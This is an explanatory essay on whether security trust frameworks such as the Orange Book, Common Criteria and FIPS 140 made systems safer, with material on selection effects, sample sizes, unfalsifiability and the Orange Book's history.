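# Have trust frameworks built on lists of properties made systems safer?

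## Trust frameworks and the path from a list to a safer system

A trust framework lists the properties that a trustworthy system should have, sets out requirements that define them, and provides a procedure for showing that a product or an organisation meets those requirements. An early and influential framework for computers was the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which first appeared in 1983 and is usually known as the Orange Book. Governments, payment card companies and standards bodies have since written many more, and frameworks for artificial intelligence now follow the same pattern. All of them rest on the expectation that a system that passes should fail less often, or do less damage when it fails, than one that nobody checked. Software security has a record of more than forty years against which to test that expectation.

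### Terms

The items on the list are trustworthiness properties, such as security, reliability or transparency. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical list: reliability, dependability, performance, resilience, safety, security, privacy and survivability. An assessor cannot check a word like "resilience", so framework writers turn each property into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard on checking and certifying, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated".

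A control is a specific measure that satisfies a requirement, such as a firewall or an access log. Controls can leave many details to the organisation. One control in the NIST catalogue requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records, the logs of who did what on a system, but the organisation decides how long to keep them. One organisation could keep its logs for a week and another for seven years, and both would satisfy the control.

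Assurance means grounds for believing that a system has the properties its maker claims. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by a committee advising the US government, explained the idea with two painted picnic tables. They look alike and seat the same number of people, but only one is made of pressure-treated lumber, and the paint hides the difference from a buyer. Even an expert cannot examine everything in software, so evaluators rely on indirect evidence such as development practices, documentation and the background of the developers. According to the report, two identical products could therefore receive different assurance ratings because one came from security-cleared staff in a guarded building, with extensive design documents, and the other did not. An assurance level reflects how thoroughly someone examined a system and how much evidence its maker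 supplied, not how secure the system is.

In an evaluation, an assessor (a laboratory, an auditor or a scanning service) compares the product or organisation with the requirements. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised outside body that the product or organisation met the requirements at a given time. Software buyers commonly use "attestation" to mean a supplier's own signed statement to the same effect. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for both kinds of statement and "declaration" for the supplier's own. Each statement has a scope, which is the part of the product or organisation and the conditions of use that it covers, and neither kind gives the buyer a legal guarantee by itself.

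Older defence documents use "certification" in yet another sense. In the Orange Book, an evaluation can cover a product apart from any setting, whereas a certification covers a whole system in the setting where people will use it. The Department of Defense warned that completing a product evaluation did not certify the product for any particular environment.

### Security and safety

Security means resisting an attacker, and safety means avoiding harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. It treats security as a composite of confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (no unauthorised alteration) and availability for authorised use. *If it's not secure it's not safe*, a short article for engineers, describes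 safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment.

The same goal can call for different controls depending on whether an adversary is present. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses the example of a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result differs, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum is useless against an attacker, who can rewrite the message and compute a new number to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

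Menon and Vidalis, writing about safety-critical systems, note that the fields of safety and security assess threats by different techniques and apply different criteria for acceptable risk. Ross Anderson, in a set of lecture slides called *Safety and Security*, observes that their processes are similar. A safety engineer goes from a hazard analysis to a safety case, and a security engineer goes from a threat model to a security policy. He also considered the two fields increasingly entangled. For example, an intruder who disables the overflow cut-out on a chemical tank can cause the accident that the cut-out exists to prevent.

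A security record is therefore evidence about safety, and it is also relevant because the institutions are alike. Whether a laboratory finds faults in the products of the vendor that pays it depends partly on the laboratory, whatever property is on the list. But the record is not conclusive. Attackers search for whatever a list leaves out, while accidental faults such as a worn valve or a noisy line are not aimed at its gaps, so a list with gaps might do poorly against intruders and still prevent many accidents. A system can also keep every intruder out and still injure people because its designers specified the wrong behaviour.

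### Confidentiality, from the list to the buyer

In this invented example, which follows real rules, a US federal agency keeps patient records on laptops. The property on the list is confidentiality. The agency turns it into a requirement that nobody outside the treatment team may read a record, even if a thief takes the laptop. The control is disk encryption, carried out by a cryptographic module, which is software or hardware that scrambles the data and unscrambles it for someone with the right key.

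The module's manufacturer then takes it to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against FIPS 140, the federal standard for such modules. During testing, the module may appear on NIST's *IUT list*, a register of implementations under test. In November 2026 the list included a module for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder. The laboratory sends its report to the government's validation programme. If the programme is satisfied, it issues a certificate and, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, puts the module on an active list for five years.

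The agency's purchasing officer consults that list because NIST regards data protected by unvalidated encryption as plain text. A manufacturer that wants to sell encryption to federal agencies therefore has to have it tested by the laboratory.

Each of these steps narrows the claim. The patients wanted their records kept private, but the certificate shows only that the laboratory's tested version of one module passed the tests in the standard. It does not cover the password taped to the laptop's lid, the clerk who emails a spreadsheet, or the other programs that handle a record after the module decrypts it. FIPS 140 is a standard for modules, so this is not a defect in it, but a buyer could easily mistake the certificate for a statement about patients' privacy. The certificate's standing can also change while the module stays the same. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies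 could put modules certified under the older version, FIPS 140-2, into new systems.

### Seven programmes

Most of the evidence about trust frameworks in software security comes from a handful of programmes:

- The Orange Book sorted computer systems into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1 for verified design.
- Common Criteria is an international standard under which accredited laboratories test a product against the security claims that its vendor makes for it.
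- FIPS 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, such as the one in the laptop.
- PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is a set of rules that card companies impose on businesses that handle card data.
- ISO 27001 is an international standard for the way an organisation manages information security, and auditors certify organisations against it.
- Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed scheme that certifies organisations on a short set of basic technical controls.
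- FISMA, the US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and its 2014 successor, obliges federal agencies to run security programmes and makes minimum controls from the NIST catalogue mandatory for them.

The first three concern products, and the other four concern organisations. Certifying a product does not guarantee that the organisation using it is well run, nor does certifying an organisation guarantee that its products are good.

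### The argument from list to safety

The reasoning that leads from a list to a safer system has four premises:

1. The list names the right properties, in terms that an assessor can check.
2. The certificate describes the system in use.
3. Assessors find the faults.
4. Organisations change their systems to comply.

If all four hold, certified systems should fail less often.

The premises form a chain, so moderate weaknesses in each of them compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the list covers 80% of the faults an attacker could exploit, that the certificate applies to the running system for 80% of those, that assessors find 80% of what is left, and that organisations repair 80% of what assessors report. The framework then removes about two-fifths of the faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If assessors find only one fault in five and nothing else changes, the figure drops to about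 a tenth, even though the list is just as good. Breaches could fall by less than faults do, since an attacker who loses one way in may use another. Frameworks may also prevent faults, because a vendor that expects an assessment may design more carefully from the start.

NIST comes close to stating the first premise when it says, in effect, that a measure of trustworthiness tells people little if the requirements behind it have gaps, are vague or cannot be checked accurately. Repeated breaches through weaknesses the list doesn't cover would count against the premise, as would an item so vague that competent assessors disagree about whether the same system meets it. The second problem was a real possibility as late as 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on how to measure dependability and security.

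Certificates would count against the second premise if they covered versions that nobody runs any longer, settings that buyers switch off, or one component of a system whose other parts let the attacker in. The National Research Council had already encountered the last problem among users, who would say that a whole network of computers from different vendors needed to be "B1", an Orange Book rating meant for single products.

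The third premise is doubtful if researchers or attackers find serious faults in certified products, provided the faults were present during the assessment and the assessor was required to look for them. A fault introduced by a later update is evidence about the certificate's scope instead, and one that the requirements didn't cover is evidence about the list.

Symbolic adoption, or box-ticking, would undermine the fourth. An organisation does this when it meets a requirement on paper without changing how its system works. New policies alongside old settings would be a sign of it. A programme's rules can also allow something similar. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the US Common Criteria programme by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, records that a vendor could respond to a flaw in a security feature by withdrawing the feature from the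 evaluation. The vendor had to fix flaws only in the remaining features, so a product could be certified with the flaw still in it.

The conclusion that a framework made systems safer needs its own evidence, such as counts of breaches or exploited flaws. It could be true even if a premise were false. Fewer breaches among certified firms could also be a selection effect, because the firms that apply for certificates may be the careful ones, which might have had fewer breaches anyway.

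### The case for lists

A list does not have to be complete to be useful. Most buyers cannot inspect a product themselves, so without criteria they have to take the vendor's word for it. Criteria at least give buyers and vendors a standard language for stating what a product does and how anyone knows. The Orange Book was meant to give users a yardstick, manufacturers guidance on what to build, and purchasers wording they could put into a contract.

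Lists can also set a minimum standard. The National Research Council described a system with sophisticated access controls and no audit facilities, which might keep many people out but would leave no record of who got in. An inexperienced buyer could order one without noticing the gap. A rating that requires both features excludes such a system, even if the buyer doesn't know why both are needed.

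A small number of ratings also gives buyers bargaining power. Secure products cost more to develop, and if every customer has different demands, a vendor might have to build each product to order, at a prohibitive price. Customers who ask for the same few ratings form a market large enough to pay for the work. The federal rule on encryption goes further, since it uses the whole government's buying power to impose a condition of sale that no single agency could have imposed on a large manufacturer.

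The Council thought that the simplicity of ratings also misled naive users into believing that they could solve a complex security problem by choosing a product with the right grade. It recommended looser groupings of requirements, with guidelines to help inexperienced users. This objection is about how people read ratings, and it doesn't refute the argument about bargaining power.

Some direct testimony also favours lists. Of 18 federal agencies that answered GAO's survey, 15 reported benefits from evaluated products, and 11 of those found them helpful in deciding what to buy. Programme officials told the auditors that evaluations found software flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited described a good influence on how they developed software. This testimony deserves weight because fixing a flaw changes a real system,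 but it comes from people who ran the programme or took part in it. The programme had never collected data on flaws and fixes, which officials blamed on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. Two or three fixes would matter much more in a product with five flaws than in one with fifty, and the programme had no figures to distinguish the two cases.

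## What would show that a framework improved safety

An outcome measure counts harms or failures, such as breaches, exploited flaws, insurance claims or deaths. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, a paper on cybersecurity metrics for policymakers, ranks harms as the most important outcomes to measure, from stolen money to compromised national security information. Certificates and audit scores are much easier to count, but they record only what applicants and assessors did, so a scheme could double its certificates in a year when breaches also doubled.

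The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which covers medium and large businesses and high-income charities, tracks both certification and the impact of incidents. In its fourth wave, in 2024, 45% of businesses held at least one of ISO 27001, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds hands-on technical tests. Between the third and fourth waves, the share with Cyber Essentials Plus rose from 9% to 15%, and the share reporting an impact from incidents fell from 54% to 36%. These totals don't show whether the newly certified businesses were the ones that avoided harm. Opinions are even weaker evidence. In other research for the UK government, 85% of Cyber Essentials users believed that the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks, but that could be true even if they suffered no fewer attacks.

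Some outcomes measure harm more directly than others. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security controls. It includes only studies of real systems that faced real attackers, with an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation. In these studies, academic researchers tended to count infected devices or network abuse, which a security team may deal with before anyone loses data or money. Insurers counted claims, which involve a tangible loss.

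### Careful firms and certified firms

If careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, selection alone can look like a large benefit. Suppose a certificate has no effect on safety, and that 500 careful firms each have a 2% chance of an incident per year while 500 careless firms each have a 10% chance. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get the certificate, the expected yearly incident rate is 3.6% among certified firms and 8.4% among the rest.

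| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

The certified firms have a 57% lower incident rate (1 − 3.6/8.4), although no firm changed anything. A larger sample would not correct the error. With 500 firms in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than twice in a thousand tries, so an analyst relying on statistical significance would be very confident of a benefit that did not exist.

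The certificate in this example still helps a buyer choose a supplier with a 3.6% risk instead of one with an 8.4% risk. But the 1,000 firms have 60 incidents a year with or without the scheme, unless careless firms lose so much business that they close or reform.

An analyst who could tell careful firms from careless ones would see the benefit disappear, because certified and uncertified firms within each group have the same rate. In practice, researchers can't identify the careful firms, so they have to adjust for things they can observe, such as size and industry. One warning sign is a control that seems to improve something it could hardly affect. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without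 it. An extra login step has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files without paying. A more likely explanation is that organisations that adopt it are also better prepared in other ways.

Selection can also make useful measures look harmful. Firms often buy security after a breach, and banks invest heavily in it but still suffer many attacks because attackers favour them. Woods and Böhme showed in *SoK*, a paper on measuring cyber risk, how simple statistics can then associate higher security spending, or even installing updates, with more compromises. Indicators of good security look much more useful once researchers account for the threats firms face and how exposed their systems are.

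In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues encountered this problem when they analysed 993 Israeli firms from an official survey. Firms with more security controls reported more incidents. To separate cause from reaction, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts how many controls a firm has but should affect incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government security guide. The guide was published in June 2017, well before the period covered by the survey's questions about incidents.

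Firms that had fully implemented the guide had an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 controls, and 42% of them had handled an incident in the past year. The other firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled an incident. If implementing the guide mattered only because it added controls, the 1.1 extra controls would account for the whole seven-point gap, or about six percentage points per control. Using a fuller model that allowed for size, industry and internet use, the researchers estimated that adopting a full set of six basic controls cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest large firms.

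That estimate depends heavily on that condition. The researchers interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm might also configure its controls better or train its staff more. The estimate would then attribute the effects of vigilance to the controls, and the instrument would reintroduce the selection effect. Even so, the study is valuable evidence that packages of controls reduce incidents, because it covers much of an economy and tries to account for the timing problem. However, it is about controls that firms said they had, and a certificate might add little or nothing to them.

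### Noticing more incidents

Certification can raise the number of recorded incidents while lowering the number that occur. Many frameworks require logs and monitoring, and a firm that starts looking will find intrusions it used to miss. Suppose a firm suffers ten intrusions a year and notices three. If it suffers six and notices five after certification, its recorded count has risen by two-thirds even though intrusions have fallen by 40%.

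Results also depend on what people count as an incident. The Israeli survey asked whether a firm had to handle any attacks, whether failed or successful. Only about a tenth of the firms that answered yes reported harm. A firm with an alert security team could easily be more likely to answer yes than a firm where nobody was watching for attacks.

Evidence from outside the firm reduces this problem. A loss large enough for an insurance claim is hard to overlook, even if the firm's logs are poor, and a researcher who scans the internet may spot an infected network before its owner does. But an insurer has data only on its customers, and a scan cannot detect controls inside the network. Researchers therefore know most about whatever is easiest to observe, which *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* calls the "searchlight effect".

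### Rare events

Even a fair comparison needs enough incidents to count. Researchers commonly plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that if certification did nothing, a study would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The second means that if the expected effect were real, the study would detect it four times in five. For incident rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of firms required in each group is approximately:

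n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the incident rate from 10% to 5% takes about 435 firms per group, more than the number of companies that build the most advanced AI models. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 per group. Both studies need roughly 45 incidents in one group and 22 or 23 in the other, so when incidents are ten times rarer, researchers have to watch about ten times as many firms.

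Real rates can be lower still. The insurer At-Bay, one of the sources in the 2024 review, reported a claims frequency of 0.12% across all organisations. A study would need about 39,000 firms per group to detect a halving of that rate. Researchers could watch fewer firms for several years, but attackers and software would change in the meantime.

Aviation is an extreme case. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, cite a requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected over the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which might mean a hundred million flights or more. If a software standard achieves this, researchers have almost no failures to compare.

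### A programme without outcome figures

The US Common Criteria programme did not collect the data needed for such a comparison. In 2006 GAO concluded that its effectiveness "has not been measured or documented". The programme did track the number of evaluated products, which grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. It also had favourable testimony from agencies and vendors, and its officials' estimate of two or three fixes per evaluation.

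Counts of flaws show little about safety unless the flaws are sorted by how much they affect security. Staff at one laboratory told the auditors that all 90 products they had evaluated had flaws in their documentation. Such a flaw could be as minor as a wrong page number or serious enough to lead an administrator to leave a system open to attack.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department consider collecting figures on findings, flaws and fixes. The department agreed and said the programme had already begun doing so, first through informal queries to laboratories and then through monthly status reports. It said the goal was to demonstrate that evaluations "provide value". Officials who collect figures for that purpose have little reason to look for evidence that evaluations lack value. A fix also doesn't show that an attack was prevented, since an attacker might never have used the flaw.

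The purchasing rules made a better study possible. From July 2002, federal policy required evaluated products in national security systems, but it exempted earlier purchases and left agencies free to choose for their other systems. Records of break-ins would have allowed a rough comparison between purchases the policy covered and those it didn't, though older products and less sensitive systems also differ in other ways.

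### Standards as an unplanned experiment

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway described a similar gap in standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft. Developers build to a standard and only later find out whether the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this an unplanned experiment because nobody knows beforehand whether the standard works, and nobody has arranged to collect the data needed to find out. They acknowledge that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but they do not accept it as proof that the standards work, because careful developers might have achieved it anyway. Several participants in a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

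It is hard to show that a standard works partly because people mean different things by "works". A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether a system is safe, or prevent particular mistakes that caused past accidents. It might give certifiers leverage over a developer who would otherwise refuse a safer design. It might also teach developers good practice or keep incompetent ones out of the market. If a standard works by keeping incompetent developers out, a study that adjusted for developers' competence could find no benefit even though the standard was useful.

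Participants in the workshop proposed several ways to test standards without counting accidents. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thought it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents, and proposed testing whether a standard's higher assurance levels leave less uncertainty about the software than its lower ones. Experts could first review the standard's text to judge whether it was worth running trials, perhaps with students, or examining companies' records. He suspected that some standards, including one for railway software, would fail the test because of how they state their requirements.

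Rushby and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a piece of software has no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is p, and faulty software fails on any given flight with probability q, the probability of n flights without a failure is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the flights accumulate, but the first stays the same. If p is 0.9 and q is one in a thousand, the probability of 1,000 flights without a failure is about 94%, and it never drops below 90% however long the aircraft fly. Assurance work gives grounds for believing that p is high. Test flights, and later each period of safe service, give some protection in case the software does have faults, so regulators can approve a small fleet at first and a larger one later.

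To estimate p, the researchers proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the corresponding kind of flaw. They also proposed checking how such systems had performed in service. DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69 for the next level down, so the answers could indicate how much extra confidence the stricter level gives certifiers. But the answers would be opinions, and certifiers who have worked with a standard for years may overlook flaws that the standard doesn't cover.

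In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, Wiels (2014) proposed trying to prove that software that conforms to a standard is correct. Wiels did not claim that this was possible, but hoped that stating the problem formally would clarify it. Even a successful proof would not cover mistakes in the specification.

A more modest approach is to test conditions that a standard needs to work, such as whether different assessors interpret a requirement the same way. Tests of the four premises in the argument from list to safety are similar. They can reveal where a framework is weak, but they cannot show that it is effective, because it may also depend on a condition that nobody has thought to test. Graydon and Holloway make this point about the approach in general.

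Secrecy hampers most of these proposals. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), a workshop paper by assessors, describes its examples only vaguely because the assessors had signed nondisclosure agreements. Officials of the Common Criteria programme described the same obstacle. Graydon and Holloway suggested a trusted broker who could collect companies' data, remove identifying details and pass the results to researchers. Evaluating a new standard might still take ten years, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts.

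### Whether evidence can remove an item from a list

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, raised a more basic problem. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a future attack may defeat it. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a control is necessary for security, since that would require showing that a system without the control is secure. For example, Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this did not prove that longer passwords were unnecessary.

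A single break-in on a system that has a control refutes the claim that the control is sufficient, so a new attack can justify adding an item to a list. No observation can justify removing one, so lists tend to grow. Herley illustrates the danger with the advice to use a unique password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

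Claiming only that a control improves security does not help much, because a defender can explain away any result that seems to contradict the claim. If firms with and without the control have the same number of incidents, the defender can say that the control, like a lifeboat, matters only in an emergency, that attackers have not yet found the weakness, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Any of these explanations may be true. For example, if an attack affects one user in a million each year, the sample-size formula shows that a study would need about 47 million users per group to detect a halving within a year.

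Herley's partial solution is to state in advance the conditions under which a control should make an observable difference. A test of lifeboats should compare passengers on ships that sank, and a test of a backup system might compare firms that had already lost their main copy of the data.

In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym argue that making falsification the test of good research reflects an outdated view of science. They were answering Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, which relies on that idea. Meteorologists cannot create hurricanes to study them, and medical researchers need to know how a treatment works as well as how patients fared in a trial. Security researchers can similarly combine case studies, natural experiments, models and, where possible, randomised trials.

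This is a good defence of security research, but it does not answer Herley's objection to mandatory lists. Several kinds of evidence together might show that a control reduced incidents among certain firms by a certain amount, but not that every firm must have it, as a mandatory requirement implies. Defenders of frameworks need only a weaker claim, such as that firms that adopt a list will have fewer incidents over the next two years than similar firms that do not. Herley accepts claims of this kind as testable, because finding no difference would count against them.

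A government that planned to require certificates from its suppliers could test such a prediction by choosing at random which suppliers had to comply in the first year and which could wait until the third. Insurers would count the losses in both groups. Random selection would prevent careful firms from selecting themselves into the certified group. If one supplier in ten had a loss each year, fewer than 1,000 suppliers would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. None of the 18 studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* was a randomised trial.

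## Whether the lists named the right properties

The Orange Book is a good test of the premise that a list names the right properties in terms an assessor can check. Many of the leading specialists of the time helped write it, it went through several drafts, and evaluations against it ran from 1984 to 1998. Two people who helped shape it have since written its history, and they disagree about what went wrong.

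### A list written for military secrets

In the 1960s the US armed forces began moving to time-sharing computers, which several people could use at once from separate terminals. They had protected secrets on older machines by running one job at a time in a locked vault. On a shared machine, secret data could be in the same memory as a program run by a user with no security clearance. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to process classified information on computers that uncleared staff also used, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

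A Defense Department task force had just concluded that this was beyond the technology of the day. Its 1970 findings became known as the Ware Report, after its chairman, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force also expected little help from commercial operating systems, because their designers had not included security controls. The department classified the report as confidential, so few people outside the national security community could learn from it.

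Later Air Force projects developed mandatory access control, the property that became central to the Orange Book. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. But anyone who can read a secret file can copy it into a public one, and so can a malicious program they unwittingly run. Mandatory access control takes the decision away from users. Every file has a classification and every user has a clearance. The system prevents users from reading files classified above their clearance, and prevents programs from writing secret data to files that less-cleared people can read.

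At first the government paid contractors to build systems with these controls. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to publish criteria for commercial products instead, and in 1981 it set up a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate them. The Orange Book followed in August 1983. An early draft named real or planned systems that its authors expected to fit each class:

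| Class | Main additions to the class below | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed every other class | None |
| C1 | User logins and discretionary access control | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability and an audit log | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access control | Honeywell's GCOS, with controls added |
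| B2 | Wider mandatory control and a structured design | Multics, a time-sharing system |
| B3 | Security code separated from other code and simple enough to analyse | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | SCOMP, Honeywell's secure communications processor |

The centre assumed that vendors would quickly get their existing products rated C2 and then add mandatory controls to reach B1, which its staff called "training wheels". It also assumed that customer demand would then lead vendors to the higher classes, where it thought the interesting work was.

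### Few vendors climbed the classes

By 1990 the centre had completed 12 evaluations at C2, including some for successive versions of the same product, and had rated three products B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

The centre then set a much lower target. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. C2 does not include mandatory access control, but the policy achieved its more limited aim. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and it became hard for an agency to buy one without a C2 rating. There were 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight. Of those 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 were at B2 or above.

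Vendors that aimed for the top classes found few buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a security consultancy. The computer maker Digital Equipment began planning an A1 system in 1981 and was testing it with outside users by late 1989, but Lipner, then a manager there, cancelled it in 1990.

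Poor sales alone do not prove that the list named the wrong property. Digital's system ran on ageing hardware, lacked Ethernet support and faced severe export restrictions, and customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations. MacKenzie and Pottinger also describe a vicious circle in which long development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, so agencies waived their security requirements and bought newer products. This shrank the market and raised the price of each copy.

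### Why customers did not use mandatory controls

Experience with the controls themselves is stronger evidence against the list. Marvin Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes ADEPT-50, a system that military staff at the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and only people allowed to see all of those files could open the new one. After a user had worked for a short time, often nobody else could open the files they created, so the rule protected secrets but stopped colleagues from sharing their work.

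According to Lipner, a later Navy experiment with military email had similar trouble, because a system built on the two rules was almost unusable when people exchanged messages at several levels of classification. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the argument itself by describing an imaginary system that moved every user and file to the lowest classification whenever it received a request. He claimed that this system still satisfied the central theorem of the standard model. Whether this refutes the model is disputed.

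Unlike the military, banks cared more about integrity than confidentiality, because an altered transaction could cost them more than a disclosed one. They also had no system of clearances to enforce. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that customers outside the military wanted features like those in the C classes, and that the A and B classes were largely irrelevant to them.

The list also had little on availability. Schaefer, who became the centre's chief scientist in 1982, had to defend the lack of explicit requirements to stop programs from blocking each other or otherwise denying service to users. Reliability was still largely a research topic, and popular techniques for improving it tended to create covert channels, hidden ways for a program to leak information, for example by varying how long it occupies the processor. A requirement that improved availability could therefore have weakened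 confidentiality.

Mandatory access control suited some users. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to build models for analysts who worked with Top Secret data, and informal reports suggest that the controls were useful there. The mistake was to assume that many other customers had the same problem. Even for military users, a higher class did not always mean better protection. Schaefer points out that when all the data on a machine has the same classification, the mandatory rules do not stop it from leaking between files. Viruses in email could cause damage on such a machine despite a verified design.

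### Disputes over what the words meant

The centre's first evaluations revealed a second weakness in the list. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 evaluators rated it C1. Lipner remembers that discussion centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file contain no data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that clearing old data would slow the system too much, though the competing product ACF2 cleared it and was rated C2. Schaefer, who presented IBM with its certificate, says instead that IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off the audit log to improve performance. RACF was the only product ever rated C1.

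In both explanations, security was traded for speed, and unclear wording plays no part in either. Lipner thinks anyone who read the requirement should have seen the problem with object reuse. The episode shows that specialists could write down a property, pick a familiar product to illustrate it, and be wrong about whether the product had it. Another example, KVM/370, would have fared even worse. The draft listed this secure version of an IBM system under A1, but its core could not distinguish individual users within each virtual machine. Schaefer says it would have received a D, despite its verified design.

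The wording caused longer disputes elsewhere. C2 required access controls on "named objects", such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether this included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. If it did, a vendor had to add access controls and audit records to every such channel. They also argued about how far the requirements applied to operators in the machine room, who could pick up the printouts. The centre opened an online forum for such questions in 1985. In 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum collected more than 2,500 entries over fifteen years.

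The authors could not settle these arguments by explaining what they had meant. Schaefer recalls that when evaluators asked about particular terms, the authors often disagreed with each other, though none of them had noticed any ambiguity while writing. One requirement was that owners be able to list people who may not open a file. The authors had not considered what should happen when a user is named on the permitted list but belongs to a group on the forbidden list. The published version also omitted the example systems, so evaluators had no agreed case to compare with a new product.

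The centre responded by treating each decision as a precedent. This made later decisions more consistent, but a single interpretation could take anywhere from weeks to years, and vendors had to make expensive design choices while they waited. Schaefer says that interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a process that became known as "criteria creep". For example, the text required very little documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own engineers did not use.

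Precedents can make a vague list checkable, but the process is slow and expensive. They also change what a certificate means, because two products with the same rating may have met different requirements if evaluators assessed them several years apart.

### Two insiders' verdicts

Lipner finds it hard to call the Orange Book anything but a failure if its aim was a rich supply of highly secure systems with mandatory controls. He sees a stronger case for success if the aim was to persuade vendors to include basic security features. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features that C2 required, including discretionary controls, later became common. But he considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. Overall, he judges that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives, partly because researchers and vendors put much of their effort into mandatory controls,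 formal models and documentation that customers did not value.

The history of the products lends his doubt some support. IBM developed RACF independently of the government's research projects and was selling it before the Orange Book appeared. Customers outside the military also wanted such features. The list may still have spread them faster or made them more uniform, but there is no comparable market without an Orange Book to check this against.

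Schaefer is more sympathetic to the list itself. He blames much of its failure on imprecise wording, a shortage of experienced evaluators and slow decisions, which drove vendors away. In hindsight he would have asked procurement officers to review the text, written a proper glossary, and stated that some requirements mattered more than others. He still defends the fixed classes. During drafting, some colleagues proposed letting vendors choose requirements from a menu to suit each application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, argued that purchasing officers were not equipped to compare technical designs and needed a simple ranking. Schaefer thinks Schell was right, and that Common Criteria, the Orange Book's international successor, produces too many slightly different sets of requirements for buyers to compare.

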